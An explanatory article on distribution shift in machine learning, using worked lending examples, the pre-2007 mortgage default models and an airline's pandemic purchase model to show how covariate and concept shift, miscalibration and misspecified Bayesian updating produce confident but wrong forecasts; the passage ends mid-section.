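# Distribution Shift: How Learned Models Fail When the Data Change, and When Confident Updating Makes It Worse

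## What a learned model assumes about its data

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Lenders, hospitals and makers of automated cars rely on models that learned from past records, which reflect the conditions when they were collected. When conditions change, the model keeps applying the old pattern. Depending on what changed, the result can range from no error to forecasts that are wrong by a factor of two or more.

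### Training and held-out tests

A model is trained on past cases, each of which pairs some inputs, x, with an outcome, y. Suppose a lender's only input is whether a borrower uses a little or a lot of the credit available on their cards. In the lender's records, 80% of borrowers have low card use, and 2% of those defaulted. The other 20% have high card use, and 10% of those defaulted. The overall default rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

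A training algorithm searches a family of possible rules f for the one with the smallest average error on the records:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of records and L, the loss, measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. The lender's rule has only two settings, a predicted default rate for each group. With squared error as the loss, the best settings are the observed rates, 2% and 10%.

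The lender wants a small average error on future borrowers. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that for the average error on past records to stand in for this, the records and the future cases must be independent draws from the same distribution. The error on the records then approaches the true average error as the number of records, n, grows. If the distribution changes, adding more old records does not close the gap between the two errors.

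Developers usually check a model on held-out data, which they set aside before training. As mmahsereci points out in *Dataset Shifts*, this check rests on the same assumption. A lender who holds back a fifth of its loans will find default rates near 2% and 10% in that fifth, because those loans come from the same months as the rest. The average forecast will match the average outcome more or less automatically. Sampling error is also small. With 80,000 low-use loans on file, the plausible range for their default rate is about 1.9% to 2.1%, but that range describes the training period and doesn't show whether next year will be similar.

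In *Validating Risk Rating Systems under the IRB Approach* (2025), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority expects banks to test their rating systems on different borrowers and on data from a different period. But the comparison data should be "structurally similar" to the original, with a similar spread of industries and company sizes, so the test does not cover a large change in who is borrowing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats such limits as part of any performance claim, so a result for an automated car covers only the roads, weather and traffic of the test, and a wider claim needs more evidence.

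Models with similar held-out scores on familiar data may also differ widely on shifted data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, cites earlier findings of this but found little of it in its own results. Excluding two datasets, scores had an average standard deviation of 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on familiar data.

### What can change

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x). For the lender, P(x) is the mix of low-use and high-use borrowers, and P(y|x) is the default rate within each group.

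In a *covariate shift*, the mix of groups changes but the rates within each group stay the same. Suppose the lender's borrowers become half low-use and half high-use. Defaults rise from 3.6% to 6%, but the model's forecasts of 2% and 10% for the two groups are still right, and its average forecast also rises to 6%. Importance weighting, which gives extra weight to the training cases most like the new ones, corrects for this kind of change.

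In a *concept shift*, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now implies a different probability of the outcome. If the mix stays at 80/20 but the default rates fall to 1% and 4%, perhaps because emergency relief helps people keep up their payments, overall defaults fall to 1.6%. The model still forecasts 3.6%, which is 2.25 times the actual rate. The loan applications look the same as before, so the lender cannot see the change until repayments come in.

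*Label shift* is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x|y), stays the same. It is a suitable assumption when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before. For the lender, label shift would mean that defaults double to 7.2% while the share of defaulters with high card use stays at five in nine. Bayes' theorem then gives default rates of 18.8% for borrowers with high card use and 4.1% for the others.

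| | Share with high card use | Default rate, low use / high use | Actual defaults | Model's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period | 20% | 2% / 10% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 2% / 10% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Concept shift | 20% | 1% / 4% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Label shift | 21% | 4.1% / 18.8% | 7.2% | 3.7% |

These definitions apply to changes of any speed. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) distinguish sudden changes from gradual or incremental ones, and note that old patterns can recur. A *regime change* is an abrupt and lasting shift of any kind. One month of strange repayment figures after a computer failure is an outlier, and a slow rise in card use over ten years is a drift.

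### Conflicting names

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, and each of the lender's two main changes fits a published definition of label shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) constant. This describes the lender's move to a 50/50 mix, which is a covariate shift in the terms above. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, defines label shift as a change in the outcomes with the inputs constant. This describes the fall in default rates, which is a concept shift in the terms above.

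Others use these terms differently. Lu and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Tamang and colleagues tie concept shift to the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. According to mmahsereci, machine learning papers often use "covariate shift" for any shift. Real cases can be hard to classify even with agreed terms. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) offers rising wages as an example of covariate shift, because a model that scores people by income may slowly fail. But if a salary that once indicated a safe borrower no longer does, P(y|x) has changed too.

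Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tried to settle the vocabulary, and most of the definitions above follow theirs. In problems like the lender's, they reserve "concept shift" for cases where P(x) does not change. They wrote that changes in both factors at once are rarer, and they considered them impossible to solve. Lu and colleagues report instead that the two changes occur together in many real applications. That seems more plausible for credit, since a recession can alter both who applies for loans and how well they repay. From here on, "concept shift" (or "concept drift") means any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. A label shift will usually be a concept shift too, as the lender's 4.1% and 18.8% show, but "label shift" applies only where P(x|y) stays the same.

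Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift does not work for inputs that never occurred in training. If all the lender's old customers had a credit card, it has no old default rate for customers without one, so it cannot compare the old and new rates. Chen and Xia instead pair each new input mostly with nearby old inputs and compare the outcome probabilities across the pairs.

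### Ranking, calibration and overconfidence

A model can put borrowers in the right order of risk and still give every one of them the wrong probability of default. *Ranking* is the ability to order cases by risk, and *calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *Internal Ratings Based (IRB) approaches*, the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), asks banks to set standards for both. It calls ranking "discriminative power".

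Ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a random defaulter has a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC of the lender's crude rule falls only modestly after the concept shift, from 0.684 in the training period to 0.652, and high-use borrowers are still the riskier group. Someone who monitored only the ranking would notice little wrong, even though the forecasts were more than double the true values. *Model-Based ROC Curve* explains that the AUC depends on the mix of cases as well as on the quality of the model. After the covariate shift, the lender's AUC falls from 0.684 to 0.677 even though both of the rule's rates are exactly right.

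FICO, which produces the most familiar American credit score, describes the score as a way to rank borrowers, not as a fixed estimate of risk. The odds of repayment at a given score have changed over the decades, including during the 2020 pandemic. VantageScore's *The Dangerous Myth of "Credit Score Inflation"* (2023) makes the same point about a rival score. A lender who assigns a fixed default rate to each score is therefore making an assumption that the companies disclaim.

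Calibration matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. The 2019 paper *Calibration*, by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, describes a comparison of two models of heart disease risk on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011 (AUC 0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110. Similarly, if the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default rate above 5%, then after the concept shift it turns away every high-use borrower, though only 4% of them would default.

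*Overconfidence* is stated certainty greater than accuracy warrants. Valdenegro-Toro calls it the worst kind of calibration error, because it gives a false sense of security. Researchers commonly summarise calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (|Bᵢ| / N) × |acc(Bᵢ) − conf(Bᵢ)|

Here |Bᵢ| is the number of predictions in group i, N is the total, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

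Overstating risk is easy to confuse with being overconfident. The lender's model predicts repayment with 98% confidence for low-use borrowers and 90% for high-use borrowers. After the concept shift, 99% and 96% repay, so the model overstates risk but is *under*confident, with an ECE of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 percentage points. A model trained in the good period would instead predict repayment with 99% and 96% confidence, and when ordinary times returned, 98% and 90% would repay. That model would be overconfident, but its ECE would also be 2 points. The formula ignores the direction of the gap, even though the first error leads a lender to turn away good customers and the second leads it to make loans that lose money.

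### Three kinds of updating

The obvious response to a shift is to update the model, but different ways of updating use quite different information. Suppose the lender has 80,000 low-use loans on file, of which 1,600 (2%) defaulted. The true default rate then falls to 1%, and 10,000 new low-use borrowers arrive.

*Bayesian revision* starts with probabilities for a set of hypotheses and adjusts them as outcomes come in, producing a posterior. A learner that assumes a single unchanging default rate will pool all 90,000 loans, of which 1,700 ended in default, and its estimate will move only from 2% to about 1.9%. The posterior will also narrow because the learner has more data. Such a model is *misspecified* because none of its possible settings matches a process in which the rate changed partway through.

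*Retraining on observed outcomes* fits the model again to newer cases. If the lender uses only the new loans, it gets the correct figure, 1%. The Drift Detection Method, a long-established procedure in the review by Lu and colleagues, tracks a model's error rate. It starts to build a replacement when errors reach a warning level and switches to it at a higher level. Van Calster and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller repair, adjusting the intercept, which is the constant that sets a regression model's overall level. For the lender, this would restore the correct average of 1.6% but give about 0.9% and 4.5% for the two groups, whose true rates are 1% and 4%.

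Retraining has to wait for outcomes, and in credit the wait is long. The default measure FICO uses to track its scores covers 12 months. The outcomes are also incomplete, because a lender that refuses all high-use borrowers never learns that their default rate has fallen to 4%. The credit literature studies this problem as "reject inference".

*Training on the model's own predictions* avoids the wait. The model labels new cases itself and is then trained further on these pseudo-labels as if they were true answers. Some forms of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it meets, work this way. In the lender's case, repayment is the most likely outcome for any low-use borrower, so all 10,000 pseudo-labels are "repaid" and the estimate drops to about 1.8%. It would drop just as far if the true rate had risen to 5%. The pseudo-labels contain no new information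 about repayment, whereas *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that coping with a concept shift inevitably requires a further phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples.

### Two claims to test

The examples suggest that confident updating can make the failure worse in two ways. The Bayesian learner's estimate improved slightly, but its certainty grew faster than was justified. With pseudo-labels and a rising default rate, the estimate would move away from the truth. These examples are invented, so real data are needed to find out how often either problem occurs in practice.

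The second claim, that overconfident models can be more dangerous than simpler ones, is harder to assess, partly because a simple model can also be overconfident. The lender's two-number rule is very simple, and it was overconfident in the reversed history. Van Calster and colleagues report that models too complex for their data tend to give risks that are too extreme, but add that models can also be too simple. Suppose an even simpler lender assigns every borrower the average rate of 3.6%. After the covariate shift, this lender understates defaults by 40%, while the two-number rule is exactly right. After the concept shift, both lenders forecast 3.6% and see 1.6%. Which model is more dangerous therefore depends on the shift and on what the lender does with the forecast.

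## How covariate shift and concept shift cause errors

A model's average error in deployment depends on how often each input occurs, which covariate shift changes, and on how wrong the model is on that input, which concept shift changes. One shift can raise the average error while the other lowers it, so the average alone is a poor guide to what has gone wrong.

### Expected loss before and after a shift

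Write P for the training distribution and Q for the distribution in deployment. The expected loss of a rule f is then

Training: R_P(f) = Σₓ P(x) × Σ_y P(y|x) L(f(x), y)

Deployment: R_Q(f) = Σₓ Q(x) × Σ_y Q(y|x) L(f(x), y)

The inner sum is the average loss for a given input, and the outer sum averages these losses over all inputs, weighting each input by how often it occurs. A covariate shift changes only these weights, while a concept shift changes the inner sums.

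Under squared error, if the lender's two-number rule forecasts a default rate f for a group whose true rate is p, its expected loss on that group is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance in who defaults, and no forecast can remove it. The second term is the model's own error. After the covariate shift, the rule's expected loss rises from 0.034 to 0.055, although both of its forecasts are exactly right, because there are now more high-use borrowers, whose outcomes are harder to predict. After the concept shift, the loss falls to 0.016 because defaults are rarer, although the average forecast is now more than double the true rate. A lender who watched only the average loss would therefore worry about the covariate shift rather than the concept shift, which is the one that made the forecasts wrong.

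For this reason theorists usually study the excess risk, which is the expected loss minus the loss of the best rule in the family. The lender's excess risk is zero after the covariate shift and 0.0008 after the concept shift.

### When a change in inputs does harm

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, argues that a change in inputs does little damage when the family of rules contains the true relation between inputs and outcomes. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss at every input. They therefore also give the lowest expected loss for any mix of inputs, so the same rule is optimal whether the model is trained on the old mix or the new one.

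How close the fitted model comes to that target depends on the amount of data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that the excess risk of an ordinary unweighted fit shrinks roughly in proportion to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of training cases, and I_S and I_T (the Fisher information) measure how much a typical training case and a typical deployment case, respectively, reveal about the model's parameters. They also proved that no other method can beat this by more than a constant factor. For the lender's two-number rule, the trace is the sum of Q(x)/P(x) over the two groups, 0.5/0.8 + 0.5/0.2 = 3.125, compared with 2 when nothing shifts. The new mix makes the error from limited data about 56% larger. That hardly matters with 100,000 loans on file, but it would matter a great deal with 100,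 because the 10% figure would then rest on 20 borrowers and about two defaults, and half of the new customers would get a forecast based on it.

Inputs that never occurred in training are harder to handle. The two-number rule has no rate for a third kind of borrower. A rule with more structure, such as a smooth curve relating default to card use, still produces a forecast, which will be good if the true relation follows that curve. This is why the theorem puts no limit on how large Q(x)/P(x) can get. But if nobody in the records used more than half of their credit, we cannot tell from the records whether the curve continues the same way above that point.

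Ge and colleagues argue that their setting is increasingly relevant because large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correct. This argument seems only partly convincing, because the main version of their theorem assumes a training loss with a single minimum and enough data relative to the complexity of the problem. They also cite a result in which the ordinary fit is provably not the best choice for a more flexible, nonparametric family. A flexible model can fit the true relation where there are data, but its flexibility doesn't make up for missing data elsewhere.

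### Importance weighting

The cruder lender gives every borrower the average rate of 3.6%. The best single rate for the 50/50 mix is 6%, so for this lender the target does change when the inputs change.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed how to correct for this. Let ℓ(x) be the average loss at input x. If P(y|x) has not changed, ℓ(x) is the same before and after the shift, and

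Σₓ Q(x) ℓ(x) = Σₓ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × ℓ(x)

The left side is the loss the lender cares about. The right side is an average over the old records, with each one weighted by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). For the lender the weights are

- low card use: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625
- high card use: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

The weighted default rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 2% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10% = 1% + 5% = 6%. This is the correct rate for the new mix, and the lender found it without new repayment data.

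The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on the 20,000 high-use loans. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For the lender it is 100,000² / 156,250 = 64,000, or 64% of the file. If only 1% of the old borrowers had high card use, their weight would be 50 and the effective sample would fall to about 4% of the file. If none did, the weight would be undefined. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for the weighted fit therefore requires a limit on Q(x)/P(x).

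Shimodaira showed that in large samples the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the best weight when the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best when it is correct. In samples of moderate size, the best choice lies somewhere between. The lender can calculate the weights by counting two groups, but with dozens of inputs the obvious approach is to estimate the two input distributions separately and divide one by the other. According to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, this tends to perform poorly because estimating a distribution is itself hard.

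Weighting also doesn't help the model tell the two groups apart. A forecast of 6% for everyone is right on average but wrong for both groups. If the lender refuses anyone whose forecast is above 5%, the correction takes it from accepting every applicant to refusing every applicant, when under that rule it should refuse only the high-use half.

The weights don't correct a concept shift, because they depend only on the mix of inputs. If the mix is still 80/20, every weight equals 1. If the lender applied weights of 0.625 and 2.5 anyway, the two-number rule would still forecast 2% and 10%, because all the loans within a group carry the same weight. The single rate would rise from 3.6% to 6%, while the actual default rate had fallen to 1.6%.

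### Both shifts at once

If the mix becomes 50/50 and the default rates also fall to 1% and 4%, the overall default rate is 2.5%. The two-number rule forecasts 6%, which is 2.4 times the actual rate.

Correcting for only the visible part of a shift can increase the error. The single-rate lender's old forecast of 3.6% is 1.1 percentage points too high. If the lender notices the change in its applicants and weights its records correctly, its forecast rises to 6%, which is 3.5 points too high. The new forecast would have been right if each group had kept defaulting at its old rate, but the rates changed.

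The total default rate is also misleading here. It fell only from 3.6% to 2.5% because the new mix raised it while the new rates lowered it. The change in rates lowers defaults by 2.0 percentage points with the old mix and by 3.5 with the new one, so dividing the total change between the two causes requires choosing a mix at which to compare the rates.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy between the two causes

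Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make that choice explicit. Their method, DISDE (for "distribution shift decomposition"), compares the old and new relations on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Writing R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the model's average loss at input x under the old and new relations, they split the change in loss into three terms:

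1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of moving from the old mix to the shared one
2. E_S[R_Q − R_P], the effect of the changed relation, measured on the shared mix
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of moving from the shared mix to the new one

The second term is the part due to concept shift, and the other two are due to covariate shift. In practice, the analyst trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and gives extra weight to cases that the classifier can't easily identify as old or new. The method needs some outcomes from the new population, but fewer than training a new model would.

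For the lender's double shift, S contains 68% low-use and 32% high-use borrowers. The average forecast error went from zero to 3.5 points, and the three terms of this change are 0, 2.6 and 0.9. The method assigns the 0.9 points to covariate shift because the rule's forecasts are furthest off for high-use borrowers, and the new mix has more of them than S does. Yet the change of mix would have caused no error by itself. The split is a useful accounting convention, but its terms do not measure the error each shift would have caused alone.

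Cai and colleagues tried the method on employment predictions from American census data and on a satellite image task in which a model trained on images from before 2013 classified land use in images from 2016 onwards.

| Training and target data | Term 1: old mix to shared mix | Term 2: changed relation | Term 3: shared mix to new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
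| People aged 25 or under to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, domain-adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

*Points of accuracy lost.*

In the first row, accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and Marylanders tend to be more educated. When the researchers added education back and retrained the model on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Because they created the shift themselves, this result mostly confirms that the method can find a known cause. In the third row, reweighting the old data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. This is a large gain for a random forest, which is a flexible model, and it is a reason not to take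 the theory to mean that only crude models need weights.

The last row shows a correction that did not reduce the total loss. Domain-adversarial training teaches a network to represent old and new images similarly. This shrank the two covariate terms, but images that the network now represented similarly had different labels in the two periods. The concept shift term therefore grew, and the total was about 7 points with or without the correction.

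The shared-distribution step fails when the two populations have no inputs in common, because there are then no inputs on which to compare the relations. When the populations overlap only partly, the step can miss concept shift outside the overlap. In the second row, the training data contain nobody over 25, so the zero in the middle column applies only to people aged 25 or under. It would still be zero if the relation had changed completely for everyone else, and all of their errors would be counted in the third term. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the same split to panels of language models that stand in for consumers, and it also confines its estimate of concept shift to inputs with adequate support in both populations. DISDE also works only for losses that are averages over single cases. AUC compares pairs of cases, so DISDE cannot divide a fall in AUC directly.

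### What produces concept shift

The Maryland example shows the most general cause, an omitted variable. If z is something the model does not see, then

P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x, z) P(z|x)

Suppose that high-use borrowers with steady jobs default 5% of the time, and those without steady jobs default 30% of the time. If 80% have steady jobs, the group's default rate is 10%. If a recession lowers that share to 60%, the group's rate rises to 15%, even though the rate for each type of borrower is unchanged. This is a concept shift for a model that doesn't have employment among its inputs, but it would be a covariate shift if employment were included. The type of shift therefore depends partly on what the modeller chose to record.

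Adding the missing variable helps only if it varied during training. Education varied within West Virginia, so the model could learn its effect. A model can't learn the effect of a variable that stayed constant throughout the training period, even if the lender recorded it carefully. Government support for borrowers in 2020 was close to this case.

A new policy can have the same effect. If the lender lets struggling customers skip payments for six months, borrowers with the same card use will have fewer recorded defaults. Sometimes only the measurement changes. If a lender starts counting a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment instead of 90, its default rate will rise even though its customers behave as before.

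People may also respond to the model or to the inputs it uses. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relations estimated from past data can break down once people's incentives change. Such responses are the most troublesome of these causes because relying on the model makes it fail.

### Mortgage default models before 2007

In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied a large case of this kind. Between 1997 and 2006, the share of subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) that American lenders securitised, or sold to investors, rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer might learn in conversation, such as that the applicant was about to lose a job. A lender that planned to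 sell the loan had little reason to look for such information.

Interest rates suggest that lenders stopped asking for information beyond credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. In 1997, these two measures explained about 3% of the variation in the rates lenders charged. By 2006, they explained about 50%.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model of loan default, to about 268,000 loans from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs included the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and level of documentation. They used it to forecast defaults within two years on later loans.

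| Year of loan | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Both kinds of shift appear here. Average credit scores rose from 611 in 2001 to 639 in 2004, which lowered the model's default forecasts, while borrowers with any given score were becoming riskier. The forecasts also became much less informative about which loans would default, so raising all of them by a constant would not have fully corrected them.

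Falling house prices are a rival explanation that matters a lot for loans from 2006, but they cannot account for the errors on loans from 2001 to 2004, because national prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model on all loans up to 2005, the shortfall for 2006 fell from 25.5 points to 15.1, and when they added house prices it fell to 6.1. Both figures understate the shortfall a lender would have faced, because the refitted model used two full years of repayments on loans from 2005, which a lender in 2006 could not yet have seen. The house-price variable also used price changes over the two years after each loan, which the lender could not have known either.

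Two further comparisons favour their account. As a placebo test, they forecast defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation grew rapidly, and the average error was under one point. Among 2006 loans, the refitted models underpredicted defaults by 20.1 points where borrowers had documented little and by 9.8 where they had documented their income and assets, so errors were larger where a loan officer's knowledge would have been more useful. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody can observe the information that lenders failed to collect. In the journal version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) state the incentive more pointedly, writing that lenders gained by making loans that rated well on the reported variables even when unreported ones looked bad.

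Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, find this explanation insufficient. They tested default models on millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016 and found that both logistic regression and machine learning methods could be very inaccurate on loans from other years, even after 2008, when the private securitisation market had almost disappeared. They argue that the link between a borrower's details at the time of the loan and the later events that trigger default is unstable in any period. Their results show that securitisation is not necessary for such a failure, but they don't show that it was harmless before 2007. The gap between the two kinds of documentation is hard to explain without securitisation or something like it. In both accounts the model lacks an important variable, but the accounts differ over whether that variable describes the borrower at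 the time of the loan or later events.

### An airline's purchase model in 2020

The change in inputs was easier to see at a large airline that used a model to predict whether customers would buy extras with their tickets. Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021) report in *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* that the developers trained the model on data from March to December 2019 and checked it thoroughly on held-out portions. Its AUC was about 75% in training but fell to 50%, no better than guessing, in tests on data from January 2020 onwards.

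During the pandemic, customers booked closer to departure, travelled alone more often and bought more one-way tickets, and the airline moved towards shorter routes. Such a change of mix can lower the AUC by itself, so even a fall to 50% doesn't show that the relation between inputs and purchases also changed. For example, if all of the lender's applicants had high card use, the model would give them all the same score and the AUC would be exactly 50%.

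Concept shift also occurred, and the evidence for it is more direct. Garg and colleagues used a causal forest, a method that estimates how an intervention changes outcomes for different kinds of people, and treated the pandemic as the intervention. They found that customers with the same recorded features had a different probability of buying than before the pandemic. They used only five features, all about the trip, so some of this difference may reflect unrecorded changes in who was flying. They did not divide the fall in AUC between the two kinds of shift, so it is unclear how much of the fall a change in inputs alone would have caused.

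### What the theorems assume

Every guarantee for covariate shift assumes that P(y|x) has stayed the same, and inputs alone cannot confirm this. Suppose the lender has its 100,000 old loans and a set of new applications, half of them from high-use borrowers. In one case, each group behaves as before and 6% of the applicants will default. In another, the groups' default rates have fallen to 1% and 4%, and 2.5% will default. The old loans and new applications are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these data must give the same forecast in both. That forecast will be wrong by at least 1.75 percentage points in one of them.

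The theorems for correctly specified models also assume that the true relation belongs to the chosen family, and the training data can test this second assumption only for the range of inputs they cover. Mathematics cannot establish how often either assumption holds, in lending or elsewhere. Relatively few outcomes would show which of the lender's two worlds is the real one. Among 1,000 new loans, about 60 would default in one world and about 25 in the other.

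## Why updating a wrong model can increase false confidence

The Bayesian lender that pooled its old and new loans became more confident, though its estimate barely moved. Such a gap between confidence and accuracy can vary in size and duration, depending on how much old data the learner holds and whether the changes continue.

### A mean that jumps

Suppose a learner estimates the mean of a series of measurements whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. It assumes that the mean never changes and starts with a flat prior over its value. Its Bayesian estimate is the average of all observations so far, and its stated error (the standard deviation of its posterior) is 1/√n after n observations. The mean is 0 for the first 1,000 observations, then jumps to 1 and stays there.

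After 100 observations since the jump, the estimate is about 100/1,100 = 0.09 with a stated error of 0.03, so the true value is 30 stated errors away. After 1,000 observations since the jump, the estimate is 0.5 and the true value is still 22 stated errors away. Yet the learner is more confident than it was before the jump, because its stated error has shrunk from 0.032 to 0.022.

After m observations following the jump, the truth lies 1,000/√(1,000 + m) stated errors from the estimate. Updating reduces this number, but it takes 249,000 new observations to bring the truth within two stated errors. Doubling the length of the calm period roughly quadruples that figure. The change is detectable much sooner, since the latest 100 observations alone average about 1, which is 10 standard errors from 0. The learner can't use this evidence because all its hypotheses assume a fixed mean.

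After a single jump, the overconfidence is worst at the start and slowly fades, but it grows if the changes continue. If the mean switches between 0 and 1 every 1,000 observations, the estimate hovers near 0.5 and is always about half a unit wrong. That is 50 times the stated error after 10,000 observations and 500 times after a million. A steady drift is worse because the actual error also grows. If the mean rises by 0.001 with each observation, the estimate is 0.5 too low after 1,000 observations and 5 too low after 10,000, while the stated error falls from 0.032 to 0.01.

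### Forgetting old data

A learner that keeps only its last 100 observations recovers fully after 100 new ones. But when the data are stable, its stated error is 0.1, about three times that of the learner with 1,000 observations. A forgetting factor has a similar effect but discards old data gradually. With a factor of 0.99, each observation's weight falls by 1% every time a new one arrives, so the weights add up to about 100 observations.

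| Observations since the jump | All data: estimate (stated error) | Last 100: estimate (stated error) | Forgetting factor 0.99: estimate (stated error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 (0.032) | 0.00 (0.1) | 0.00 (0.1) |
| 50 | 0.05 (0.031) | 0.50 (0.1) | 0.39 (0.1) |
| 100 | 0.09 (0.030) | 1.00 (0.1) | 0.63 (0.1) |
| 500 | 0.33 (0.026) | 1.00 (0.1) | 0.99 (0.1) |
| 1,000 | 0.50 (0.022) | 1.00 (0.1) | 1.00 (0.1) |
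| 10,000 | 0.91 (0.010) | 1.00 (0.1) | 1.00 (0.1) |

*Average estimates, ignoring noise. The true mean is 1 after the jump.*

Even the short window is overconfident for a while. Halfway through its recovery, its estimate is five stated errors from the truth.

The best window depends on how often the mean jumps. If jumps of size 1 come every T observations, a window of w observations has an average squared error of roughly 1/w + w/(3T). The first term is noise, and the second is error from slow recovery after each jump. The sum is smallest at w = √(3T), which is about 55 observations for a jump every 1,000 and about 173 for a jump every 10,000. A learner that has never seen a jump has no data for estimating T. Forecasters face the same choice of window whenever the average of a series may have shifted.

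Engineers know the problem from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy readings. The filter corrects its estimate by a fraction K, the gain, of each surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

If the engineer specifies that the object never moves, the gain K falls as 1/n, where n is the number of readings, and the filter computes a plain average. If the object does move, new readings soon barely change the estimate, and the true error can grow far beyond the error the filter reports, which engineers call divergence. The usual remedy is to add process noise, which means assuming that the object moves randomly between readings with variance q. If the reading noise has variance 1, the gain then settles where K²/(1 − K) = q. Assuming movements with a standard deviation of about 0.01 keeps the gain at 0.01, which matches a forgetting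 factor of 0.99.

### How a posterior settles on a wrong hypothesis

The jumping mean is one case of a more general problem. Suppose a lender considers only two possible default rates, 1% and 4%, and the true rate is a constant 2%. Each repaid loan slightly raises the odds of 1%, and each default multiplies the odds of 4% by four. After 10,000 loans with 200 defaults, a lender who started with even odds is almost certain that the rate is 1%, half the true rate, with posterior odds of about 36 billion to one.

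This happens because a posterior compares the hypotheses only with one another. The usual measure of how far a hypothesis p lies from the true distribution p* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p*‖p) = Σₓ p*(x) log [p*(x) / p(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a hypothesis from the truth is the average difference between the log probability that the true distribution gives to what happens and the log probability that the hypothesis gives to it. The divergence is 0.0039 per loan for the 1% hypothesis and 0.0063 for the 4% one. The log posterior odds in favor of the 1% hypothesis therefore grow by an average of 0.0024 with each loan. This makes the odds themselves grow exponentially, although neither hypothesis fits any better than it did at the start.

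*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gave the classic result for a learner whose model is wrong. Under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. If there is only one such hypothesis, the learner becomes certain of it, even though it is false. Berk also showed that there may be several, in which case the posterior need not settle on any of them. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the concentration result to much larger families of hypotheses and studied how fast the posterior concentrates.

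### Intervals of the wrong width

The least bad hypothesis can still be useful. For example, a model that assumes the wrong shape for the noise but can represent any mean may estimate the mean correctly. However, the learner's uncertainty about that estimate may still be wrong.

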